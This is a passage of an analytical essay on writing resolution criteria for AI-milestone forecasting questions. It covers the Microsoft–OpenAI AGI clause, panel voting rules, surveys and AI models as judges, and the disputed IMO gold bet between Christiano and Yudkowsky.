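| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to the models | At "AGI" |

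Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in March, and the panel had confirmed in September that the system had existed since the previous November. The computing limits would have ended in March and the revenue share in September. The exclusive rights could have ended in November, March or September. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the revenue share at about 20%, so for every $10 billion that OpenAI earned between March and September, about $2 billion would have depended on which date applied. The contract may be clearer than the announcement, but forecasters and investors had only the announcement.

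Only a declaration by OpenAI would have started the process, and it isn't obvious what would have counted as one. Reuters reports that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025. AGI Society quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of AGI in September 2026, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Nobody seems to have treated either remark as a formal declaration. A brief can prevent disputes over what counts as a declaration by requiring a signed notice that names the system.

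Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after events such as hurricanes. Vague early bonds led to long disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a storm in 2008, and the industry moved to triggers like the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of experimental drugs similarly tie payments to regulatory approval before a set date. The comparison is fair, but no instrument measures AGI the way a gauge measures wind. The companies could have avoided disputes by choosing a measurable trigger such as revenue, but the clause would then no longer have depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

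OpenAI and Microsoft eventually did roughly that. On 27 February 2026, they said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

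That is probably right for the parts that mattered most. But the April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the clause on research methods and the computing limits may survive. No panel is known to have been appointed. AGI may also still be a trigger in other deals. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

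### What the three briefs left open

The table compares what the organizers, the question's author and the two companies published.

| Point to settle | 2019 council | Metaculus committee | Microsoft–OpenAI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Comes from each question | One system meets all four criteria | OpenAI's declaration of AGI |
| Date or confirm | Comes from each question | Confirms, and a separate rule gives the date | Confirms |
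| Evidence and cut-off | Reading material, no cut-off | No rule | Unpublished |
| Standard of proof | Comes from each question | No rule | Unpublished |
| Voting rule | Majority | Majority | Unpublished |
| Abstentions | No rule | No rule | Unpublished |
| No verdict | No rule | Question stays open | Unpublished |
| Reasons | Not required | No rule | Unpublished |

The lower half of the table is emptier than the upper half, perhaps because people who set up a panel expect it to reach a verdict.

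The panel's brief needs two dates, a deadline for the system to exist and a cutoff for the evidence judges may read. If a system had to exist by December, a report from the following February may be the best evidence that it did. But without an evidence cutoff, somebody can always ask the panel to wait for one more study. The brief also needs a rule on whether judges may see confidential material. A panel working for two companies could inspect an unreleased model, but if a forecasting panel did so, forecasters couldn't check its verdict.

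Judges may also find that the data they were told to use doesn't exist. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* defines a "leading lab" as one whose training run in the last two years came within a factor of 100 of the largest ever. This definition is precise, but judges can apply it only if somebody keeps a record of the largest runs. For cases where the data is missing, the brief can borrow the order of fallback rules and specify when an estimate is acceptable.

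*The standard of proof* can determine the verdict. If all three members of the Metaculus committee were 70% sure that a system met the criteria, they should vote yes under a "more likely than not" standard and no under a 95% standard. If the text set no standard, each member would have to choose one, and they might not notice that they had chosen different ones.

A missing verdict usually helps somebody. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have kept paying Microsoft for as long as the panel deliberated. If a forecasting question resolves to no when the panel hasn't decided by the deadline, people who bet on no benefit, and every abstention becomes a no vote. Annulling the question is more neutral, but then a judge who expects to lose the vote can try to prevent the vote.

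A panel's reasons matter most if other questions will use the same terms. The 2019 council didn't require its members to explain their votes, yet the organizers planned to add its verdicts to a public dictionary to guide later cases. If the council had ruled that a game-playing program did use hard-coded knowledge, the next question writer would also need to know whether the judges objected to the physics simulator or to the design of the network. If reasons are published, though, a judge may hesitate to say that a former employer's model isn't as good as advertised. The organizers considered letting people report what was said at a meeting but not who said it, which would mostly solve this problem.

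### Five judges and a 95% bar

Suppose a question resolves yes if a panel is at least 95% confident that a system would have passed a test. The five judges give 97%, 96%, 96%, 90% and 60%. Whether the panel is confident enough depends on how somebody combines the numbers:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of judges at 95% or more | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Median | 96% | Yes |
| Mean | 87.8% | No |
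| Mean without the highest and lowest | 94% | No |
| Unanimity | 3 of 5 | No |

With an odd number of judges, the majority and the median always agree, because the median reaches the bar exactly when more than half of the judges do. The mean is much stricter when the bar is as high as 95%. Even if four judges were certain, a fifth who gave less than 75% would pull the mean below the bar, so each judge nearly has a veto.

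A judge can also move the mean by exaggerating. A judge who believes 90% but wants a no can enter 10%, which lowers the mean by 16 points and leaves the median unchanged. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly the fifth judge disagrees, and a judge at 60% may have noticed a flaw that the others missed. A majority vote followed by a discussion and a second vote seems better than either formula, because the others hear the objection before the final vote.

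Abstentions can also change the verdict. If any of the three judges above the bar abstains, two of the remaining four are above it, which is not a majority. If the judge at 60% abstains, three of the remaining four are above the bar, but the mean is 94.75%, which still gives a no. The brief should therefore specify whether a yes needs a majority of the votes cast or of the whole panel.

It also matters what the judges vote on. The Metaculus committee has to decide whether one system meets four criteria. Suppose everyone agrees about the two written tests but not about the Turing test and the model car:

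| | Turing test | Model car | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question's author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First expert | Yes | No | No |
| Second expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system passes if the panel votes on each criterion in turn, but fails by two votes to one if it votes once on the whole question. The results differ only because of the voting method. A single vote is probably safer for a list of tests, since otherwise the panel could declare AGI although most of its members think the system fell short. Voting on each criterion gives clearer reasons, so the judges could do that first and let the overall vote decide.

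For questions about when something happened, each judge can name the earliest date on which they would have voted yes, or answer "not yet", which counts as later than any date. The median date is then the first on which a majority would have voted yes. If three judges answer March 2033, November 2033 and "not yet", the panel's date is November 2033.

### A sample brief for 2035

The following brief is an illustration. No platform uses it, and its thresholds are only examples.

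> **Question: Will an AI system be able to do most remote jobs by the end of 2034?**
>
> 1. *Purpose.* The question is meant to establish whether employers could use AI to replace most remote workers.
> 2. *Proposition.* Decide whether a single AI system existed by 31 December 2034 that could do at least eight of the ten jobs below for three months, as well as an experienced employee and at no greater cost. The system may receive the instructions and feedback that a manager would give an employee, but no other human help. The jobs are accountant, software developer, customer-support agent, translator, paralegal, market researcher, graphic designer, recruiter, technical writer and insurance claims handler, as people did them remotely in 2026.
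> 3. *Date.* Answer yes or no. You do not have to decide when the system first existed.
> 4. *Evidence.* Use only evidence that was public by 31 March 2035. A developer's claim counts only if somebody outside the company has checked it. Nobody needs to have tested the system in every job.
> 5. *Standard.* Vote yes if you think the proposition is at least 80% likely to be true. Otherwise vote no.
> 6. *Voting.* The five judges vote privately, discuss the case and vote again. Only the second vote counts, and an answer needs three votes. Abstain only if you have a conflict of interest.
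> 7. *No verdict.* If neither answer has three votes by 30 June 2035, the platform annuls the question.
> 8. *Doubtful wording.* If a phrase has two reasonable meanings, choose the one that fits the purpose better. Do not depart from clear wording.
> 9. *Reasons.* Publish each judge's vote, probability and reasons.

Under item 8, judges break ties by the spirit of the question, which item 1 sets out. The rule on abstentions is included because an unsure judge doesn't need to abstain. For example, the instructions clearly require a judge who thinks the proposition is 60% likely to vote no.

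Suppose that in 2034 independent researchers place a commercial system in ordinary companies for three months, and it does nine of the ten jobs as well as experienced staff, at half the cost. This case is clear, so all five judges vote yes. They don't need to discuss the tenth job, or whether many employers have bought the system.

In a borderline case, a similar study covers only seven of the jobs, and the system succeeds in all of them. Nobody has tried it as a paralegal, a recruiter or a claims handler, because companies worry about being sued. The judges have to estimate the chance that it could do at least one of those three jobs.

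Suppose a judge gives each job a 50% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

and the judge should vote yes. If the same weakness would make the system fail at all three, the chance is only 50% and the judge should vote no. The panel might end up with 88%, 85%, 82%, 70% and 50%. Three judges are above 80%, so the question resolves yes, although the mean is 75%. If one of those three had once worked for the developer and had to abstain, the vote would be two against two and the platform would annul the question. A reserve judge would prevent that.

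Suppose a panel faces a case the author didn't foresee. The system does all ten jobs well, but when it gets stuck, it hires a person through a freelance website. It pays from its own budget and still costs less than an employee. Read literally, item 2 rules this out, because the freelancers' help isn't a manager's instructions or feedback. But experienced employees also ask colleagues for help, and a judge could argue that "no other human help" was only meant to stop the developer from propping up the system.

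If the judges agree that the phrase is ambiguous, they can consider the criterion's purpose. A system that hires people for 2% of the working hours could clearly replace most remote workers. One that hires them for 60% is closer to an employment agency. At 20%, the purpose doesn't settle the question, since most remote workers would lose their jobs but many would find work helping the AI. But if three judges think the wording is clear, the answer is no even at 2%.

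The author could have avoided the problem by allowing human help up to a stated share of the hours, say 5%. Asking a few people to invent strange ways of meeting the criteria before the question opened might have revealed the use of freelancers. That exercise wouldn't catch everything, so the brief for a question that runs this long could also let the judges publish their reading of a doubtful phrase as soon as somebody raises it. Forecasters would then have years to adjust to a ruling made in 2029, instead of first learning of it in 2035, when they could no longer adjust.

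## Naming a person, a survey or an AI model as the judge

Writing a brief for a panel takes a lot of work, and some question writers avoid most of it by asking forecasters to predict someone's later opinion. They ask whether a particular person will say that AGI exists, how many experts will say so in a survey, or what an AI model will conclude, and leave AGI undefined. Such questions are still about AGI, and they can be resolved. Karger and colleagues warn that rigorous answers to the questions policymakers care about most may take decades. But an opinion can differ from what actually happened, and how it differs depends on whose opinion it is.

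### Will Nick Bostrom say so?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a question titled "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI". Bostrom is the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. Forecasters gave the probability of a yes by three dates, and Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the medians:

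| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Number of forecasters | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

Naming Bostrom has an advantage over listing tests, because a person can take account of AI systems that nobody imagined in 2022. Bostrom has also written a lot about the subject, so forecasters can make a reasonable guess at his standard.

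Bostrom may die before he can rule. He was born in 1973, so he would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100, yet the superforecasters put 54 of their 75 percentage points after 2050. If he lived to 90, and their probability rose evenly between 2050 and 2100, it would have reached only about 35% when he died. The forecasts for 2100 therefore make sense only if somebody else could rule in his place, if forecasters expected people to live much longer, or if they were forecasting AGI itself and paid little attention to Bostrom's role.

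He could also stay silent. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* quotes him saying that the world appears to be "on the track towards" AGI, which doesn't affirm that it exists. He might never go further, perhaps because he has come to dislike the term or doesn't want to encourage a race between companies. The question would then resolve no, although his silence would be very weak evidence against AGI. A writer could reduce this risk by arranging to ask the person the same yes-or-no question every January.

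A change of mind is harder to handle. If Bostrom said in 2031 that AGI existed and took it back in 2033, the criterion "affirms by 2050" would still be met, even if the first remark was hasty and the retraction was carefully considered. Requiring the same answer two years in a row would help, but not if his idea of AGI became more demanding as AI improved, because he could then keep answering no without noticing that his standard had changed.

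If a question names an office as its judge instead of a person, it can still be resolved after the person dies, but not if the office is abolished. According to the biography in *Media resources and contact information*, Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in April 2024. A 2022 question that named the institute's director as judge would have had no judge after that.

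We also don't know how high a bar forecasters thought Bostrom would set. A second question in the tournament, on "advanced AI", used four tests much like the ones on Metaculus, and the superforecasters' median date for that was 2060. Drawing a straight line between their Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives even odds in about 2077, so they seem to have thought his standard would be harder to meet than the four tests.

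A survey after the tournament points the other way. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 25%. Both groups had given a much higher chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. These forecasts are consistent only if people expected him to affirm something less than the survey's definition, or to affirm AGI by mistake. Hadshar thinks the forecasters' views look inconsistent. That may be the simplest explanation, although many more people answered the survey, and it offered no reward for accuracy.

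The tournament's scores depended partly on predicting other people's forecasts, so participants, strictly speaking, had to estimate what others would expect one philosopher to say about AGI.

### What will the experts say in 2030?

A survey doesn't depend on one person's health or mood. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public. One of its first questions gave respondents three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. They had to predict what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

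- *Slow progress*: AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". It can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. In some homes a robot can make coffee and load the dishwasher.
- *Rapid progress*: as Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* summarized it, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.
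- *Moderate progress* falls between the two.

The descriptions are about what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts if an AI system has it, is about as reliable as a 2025 professional, and costs no more.

Critics complained that this is still vague. One thought that the slow scenario already described something close to AGI, and wanted an option for less progress. A co-author replied that some panelists thought the opposite, that the slow scenario had already happened. One participant wrote that moderate progress sounded achievable "even today". As the same author agreed, "best matching" also covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario, so anyone who expects no further progress can choose "slow". But the "slow" answers then combine people who expect robot dishwashers with people who expect AI not to improve at all.

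Uneven progress makes the choice harder. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. Planned Obsolescence reported in August 2026 that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics within a couple of months, so AI has already exceeded that scenario in mathematics, though household robots may still fit it. A panelist in 2030 could find that AI fits "rapid" in mathematics and "slow" in household robotics, and the only instruction for weighing the two is to choose the best match overall.

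The other criticism was about what the numbers mean. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the experts had predicted each scenario's share of a vote, which is different from its chance of happening. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

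An expert's best prediction of the share depends on three numbers:

expected share = P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21.5%

The answer is more than twice the expert's own probability. With the same two shares, an answer of 23% implies that the expert's own probability is about 12%. If the expert expects shares of 60% and 5%, the same answer implies 33%, so a reader who sees only the 23% can't tell which probability the expert holds.

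The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose someone is 51% sure that AI will transform the world by 2030, in which case everybody would choose "rapid", and otherwise expects no progress at all. Their best answer is 51% if the penalty is the squared error, as it is for LEAP, but 100% if it is the absolute error. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one of the forecasters later admitted to misreading the question.

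The institute accepted the point and corrected both the paper and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers also defended the design. They argued that somebody can count the votes and score the predictions in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They added that a stubborn panelist who would call any progress rapid might still be good at predicting how colleagues will vote.

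Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but not only the vote, because one number can't separate what an expert believes about AI from what they believe about the panel. Asking for both a predicted vote and the expert's own probability that the milestone is met would take little extra time. The institute could score the predicted vote, and readers could use the probability.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute worded its AGI question better, asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A majority will either agree or not, so the answer is a genuine probability, though it is still about the panel's opinion.

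The panel may also change before it votes. Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the one in spring 2026. If 30% of a panel would choose "rapid" and half of the others lose interest and leave, the share choosing "rapid" rises to 46% without any change in AI. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, so a change in the mix of professions should matter less than a change in how enthusiastic the panelists are.

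Answers to broad questions also change over time. The institute twice asked participants to rate, on a ten-level scale, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. After nine months, 15% had raised their forecast and 11% had lowered it by more than one level. New evidence can explain some of this, but the changes in both directions suggest that some participants read the scale differently the second time.

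### Ten predictions and two AI models

An AI model is much cheaper to consult than 339 experts. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra used two models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to help score ten predictions made in January, according to Planned Obsolescence. Each prediction was about whether AI could do a particular task by the end of the year. Cotra had given five of the tasks about an 80% chance each, and five harder ones about 20%.

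| Area | 80% prediction | In August | 20% prediction | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding | Not met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not met |
| Making games | A passable two-hour story game | Probably met | A ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not met |
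| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | A paper fit for a top journal | Met "in spirit" |

The models disagreed about the birthday party, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view that no AI had done it. Fable first judged that AI had already succeeded at the four-minute film, and several companies do advertise products that seem to do this. But when Cotra asked the models for their best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around, and Cotra marked the prediction as not yet met.

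Both models judged that the story game had probably been made, citing games on the online store Steam that their sellers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that those games had taken more human work than the single paragraph of instructions the prediction allowed, but kept the verdict, reasoning that a good general-purpose setup could probably produce such a game. That counterfactual criterion wasn't in the prediction. Similar reasoning about the birthday party led only to a verdict of "unclear".

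The journal paper prediction was that AI would "write a paper" from scratch. AI had certainly done the mathematics, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain it well enough to write the paper without help. Cotra called the prediction ambiguous but felt it had been "beaten in spirit", because Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics in January.

The two doubtful cases greatly affect the score. If the year had ended in August, counting the party as done and the paper as not done would give Cotra an average Brier score of 0.10 over the ten predictions. The opposite verdicts, which Cotra leaned towards, would give 0.22. That is the least flattering combination, so there is no sign that Cotra bent the rules to look good. An outsider betting on these predictions would still have needed to guess what Cotra had in mind in January.

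Cotra also says that Sol ran on its quick "Instant" setting for part of the conversation, because of a payment problem, and on "High" for the rest. A question that named "Sol" as its judge would not have specified which setting to use.

### A test of automatic resolution

In their January 2026 study, Bosse and colleagues left nearly all the work to AI. Their agents turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents rated the drafts, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating for quality, clarity and how easily an agent could resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro then searched the web for the answers. When the three disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 also gave a verdict.

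The paper estimates that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Both figures come from the expert's check of 100 questions, which found three that deserved annulment and four with the wrong verdict. Bosse and colleagues then applied a common correction for small samples, which amounts to adding one imaginary case of each kind:

(3 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) = 3.9% unsound

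(4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) = 4.9% wrongly resolved

With so few cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The 95% also looks less impressive given that a program that always answered no would have been right about 71% of the time.

The system was worst at recognizing broken questions. In two of its four errors, it answered a question that the expert would have annulled. If 3.9% of all 1,499 questions deserved annulment, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled five, each time because of Opus. Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's tendency to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. The instructions may also have contributed, because the published prompt mentions annulment but lets the agent enter only "True" or "False" as a resolution.

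The comparison with Metaculus is closer than the figures of 4% and 8% suggest. The uncertainty range around the agents' figure includes the Metaculus figure. Outside forecasters also rejected 12 of the 149 questions they reviewed, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, although some of those might have resolved without trouble.

The questions have little in common with ambiguous milestones. Typical ones are whether the US will record 2,000 measles cases in 2025 and whether a regulator will approve a certain eye drug. The agents had instructions to replace vague events with countable ones, such as more than ten missiles within 24 hours in place of a war between China and Taiwan. A question about whether AI can do most remote jobs would have failed the clarity check or been rewritten as a different question, so the 95% doesn't show how well an AI model would judge it.

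One of the system's weaknesses probably does carry over. It struggled to establish that something had not happened when nobody would have reported it. In one case, the Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list because they took a lack of search results as proof that nothing had been added. An AI milestone that a company has reached in private would present the same difficulty.

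### Instructions for an AI judge

An AI judge needs most of what a human panel needs, along with some things that nobody has to tell a person:

- *Model*: the exact version, its reasoning setting, the tools it may use, and a replacement in case the company withdraws it.
- *Outcomes*: yes, no and annulment, with the conditions for each.
- *Wording*: whether to apply the text literally or use the question's purpose to settle doubts.
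- *Missing evidence*: when a lack of reports counts as a no.
- *Repetition*: how many times to run the model, and who decides if the answers differ.
- *Record*: every source and search, with archived copies.

The model version matters because models differ even on simple points. One question was whether a US government website had listed certain road-safety grants during a given period. Depending on its instructions, Opus either found archived copies from those months or recognized that nobody could check. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period and answered. The differences may well be larger on AGI. In *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024), 16 language models gave varying estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030.

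A model can also give different answers to the same question. Two of the three Gemini agents had identical instructions but gave different answers to 70 of the 1,499 questions (4.7%), even though the filters had selected those questions for clarity. The third agent had a different prompt, and its answers differed from each of the others' on about 100 questions. The result of a single run therefore depends partly on chance, and an author who is free to rerun the model can stop when it gives an answer they like.

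The prompt used by Bosse and colleagues tells the agent to be "extremely literal" and to always put the criteria above a reasonable interpretation of the question. A judge with that instruction would probably have rejected Cotra's journal paper. Literal reading suits questions about measles cases, but for a milestone twenty years away, it would be better to give the model the author's statement of purpose to use when the criteria could support either answer.

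The same prompt requires the agent to write a justification that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, then to assume that the justification contains one subtle mistake and say where it might be. Any brief could include this requirement, and a human can check such an answer much faster than a bare verdict.

A question can name as judge either today's model or the best one available when the question resolves, and the choice is difficult. Forecasters can test a fixed model with invented evidence, which no human judge would tolerate, and so learn years in advance how it would rule on a borderline case. But by 2035 a 2026 model will be a poor judge of evidence about far more capable systems, and a developer could rewrite its announcement until the model answered yes. A future model is harder to manipulate, but forecasters have to predict the verdict of a model that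 doesn't exist yet.

The last problem is that an AI judge may have to rule on itself, a related model or a competitor. Fable's own victory at Pokémon was part of the evidence for one of Cotra's predictions, but this did no harm because anyone could check the victory. Asking Fable whether it is AGI would be riskier, because Anthropic trains how Fable describes its own abilities and could unintentionally make it overstate or understate them. In both disagreements that Cotra describes, Fable's verdict was more favorable to AI, but two cases are far too few to show a bias, and neither was about Fable's own work.

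The resolution study had a mild version of this problem, because Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and also came first as a forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If Gemini misreads a source the same way when forecasting and when resolving, its mistake looks like a good forecast. If 2% of the verdicts were wrong, and on those questions Gemini gave the true answer a 10% chance and GPT-5 gave it 30%, the errors would shift the comparison by 0.008 in Gemini's favour, about half the gap. The real effect is probably smaller, since GPT-5 had done the research for both sets of forecasts.

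Excluding every model whose maker has an interest in the answer would leave few good judges. For example, the makers of both Sol and Fable have an interest in whether OpenAI has built AGI, because Sol is OpenAI's model and Fable is its main rival's. A writer could use both models and accept a yes only if they agree, but they may still make the same mistakes because they read the same web pages. For a milestone that matters, it seems safer to let the models gather evidence and leave the verdict to people. Cotra caught the error about the four-minute film this way, by asking for the best examples and looking at the fish.

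## Disputed resolutions of AI questions

In November 2021 two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three hard problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and the cutoff for gold changes from year to year. The disagreement became a public bet and then the subject of several prediction markets, which treated the same AI results very differently.

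### The bet

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, and a market on Manifold reproduces them. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold there, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They borrowed most of the conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that could win gold. In the challenge, the AI receives each problem in a formal language, writes a proof that a computer can check, and has as much time as a human contestant. Its developers must make it open source before the first day of the contest.

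The two men staked credibility, not money. An observer can work out how much each outcome should count by dividing one forecast by the other:

AI wins gold: 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

No AI wins gold: 0.92 ÷ 0.84 = 1.1

Somebody who had trusted both men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a yes, but Christiano only about 1.1 times as much after a no. (Christiano agreed that one bet shouldn't really move anyone that far, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.)

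Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year. He would have liked to choose that problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to a rule in advance. The hardest problem would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it would be problem 3. Critics pointed out that a problem can be very hard for people but almost mechanical for the right program, so the rule might pick out a problem that was easy for an AI.

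A bigger difficulty was that the text already stated the prediction in two different ways. Yudkowsky called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because it could make the answer no even if the capability existed. He restated his 16% as the chance of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's summary kept the phrase "made before the IMO", and Yudkowsky never corrected it.

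Yudkowsky and Christiano had put their probabilities on slightly different events. If a company had finished a model in October 2025 that could solve that July's problems, Yudkowsky would have been right under his own wording but not under Christiano's summary. Christiano later wrote that he would have gone up to about 10% for a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. His number would have been far higher for a version that allowed any past Olympiad at any time.

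### Either man could settle it

The Manifold market would resolve yes "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge that an AI has succeeded at this task". This wording avoided a choice between the two versions. About 2,900 people traded on the market.

One trader on Manifold objected that this favoured yes, and the arithmetic supports the objection. If each man had an independent 20% chance of accepting a doubtful result, the chance that at least one would accept it is

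1 − 0.8² = 36%

If the market had required both, the chance would have been 4%. The clause also gave equal weight to acknowledgements from two men with opposite interests. One from Christiano would have been strong evidence because he would have been conceding the bet, while Yudkowsky would have been claiming victory. A market that resolved yes only when Christiano conceded, with a named third person to decide if he refused, would have been harder to win on a technicality.

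The market's creator confirmed on Manifold that one yes would be enough, though he would first give the two men time to confer. He also said that the deadline was "end of 2025" unless Yudkowsky objected. A trader then asked what would happen if everyone agreed that an AI had won gold, but nobody knew how long it had taken or how many attempts it had made, and neither man commented. Somebody replied that this would be very surprising, and that if the time was unclear, it might be best to wait for more information before resolving the market.

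A Manifold user asked Yudkowsky whether he would rule on borderline cases. He apparently replied that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had been settled and hopefully write it up. This is a reasonable way to run a friendly bet, but it gave traders nothing to base a forecast on. Manifold also had a version of the market that used its sweepstakes currency instead of play money. That version seems to have resolved N/A in December 2024, and someone explained in a reply to a trader that the criteria were not good enough for that kind of market.

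### Four quarrels before the contest

Traders had plenty of time to find gaps in the criteria. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's Olympiad, enough for a silver medal but one point short of gold. Much of the later argument was about whether a similar performance with one more point would have counted.

The time limit was the clearest obstacle. DeepMind's systems had solved some problems in minutes but needed up to three days for others. Some traders thought the limit hardly mattered, because a company could divide the work among more computers. Others expected companies to ignore the limit and aim for the best score, so the market would resolve no even though everyone called the AI's result gold.

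*Formal input* raised the question of how much people had helped. Humans had translated the 2024 problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A critic noticed that the Lean version of problem 6 contained the number 2, which was the answer contestants had to find. The system had in fact found the number itself, by generating several hundred guesses, eliminating most of them with simple counterexamples, and trying to prove the rest. However, the criteria had no rule for what to do if humans had supplied the answer.

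The requirement to open-source a system before the contest ensured that nobody could train that version on the problems afterwards. Once the condition was dropped, traders needed another reason to believe a company's dates. One trader refused to bet because solutions appear online within about a day of the exam, so any model released late in 2025 might have been trained on them, whatever its developer said about its training data.

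*The year of the problems* was disputed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 models were new. A trader on Manifold argued that if o3 got gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them, the bet would be settled "at least in spirit". Another trader replied that this wouldn't meet the condition because o3 had not existed before the 2024 contest, and bet 10,000 units of play money on no. A third worried that one of the two men who had made the bet might say he had won in spirit but lost by the letter, so the market would have to be resolved on a statement that both conceded and denied defeat. Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

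### Christiano's conditions

Before the July 2025 contest, Christiano posted a much longer statement on Manifold of what would make him concede. It answers most of the traders' questions:

- The AI can work in ordinary language or a formal one. People may translate the problems, but the translation must not make them easier for a human or include an answer that the contestant is supposed to find.
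- There is no partial credit, so only complete solutions count towards the score.
- The AI has four and a half hours for each day's problems, on as many computers as its developer likes.
- Before the contest, the software must be written, the computers must exist, and somebody must have chosen which version to run.
- A company can't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. If a system has a 10% chance of gold on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly include a success.

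Christiano had a rule for a company that reported its times problem by problem. If an AI solved one of the day's problems almost instantly and failed to solve another, he would assume it had split the day equally between the two harder ones, at two and a quarter hours each, so a two-hour solution would count but a three-hour one would not.

But he allowed different companies to make separate attempts. If ten companies each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one gold would be 89%. That fits a bet about whether *any* AI could do it, but one gold wouldn't show that a typical leading system would have won.

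Where the grading was uncertain, Christiano planned to resolve the question to his own probability that an Olympiad jury would have given full credit. The Manifold market had no such rule because it depended on an acknowledgement of success, and it is unclear whether "70% likely to be gold" counts as one.

These conditions would have been excellent if they had been published in 2022, but they appeared after people had been trading for years, and Christiano was one of the two parties to the bet. He said he was willing to be persuaded of a different approach. He also said Yudkowsky might reasonably claim victory on a result from late 2025, in which case "we just weren't predicting the same event."

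### Gold without the hardest problem

The market had reached about 85% in early 2025. It then fell to 45% by July, partly because the leading language models scored below 5% on the American olympiad in March. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the human time limit. The price jumped to 93%.

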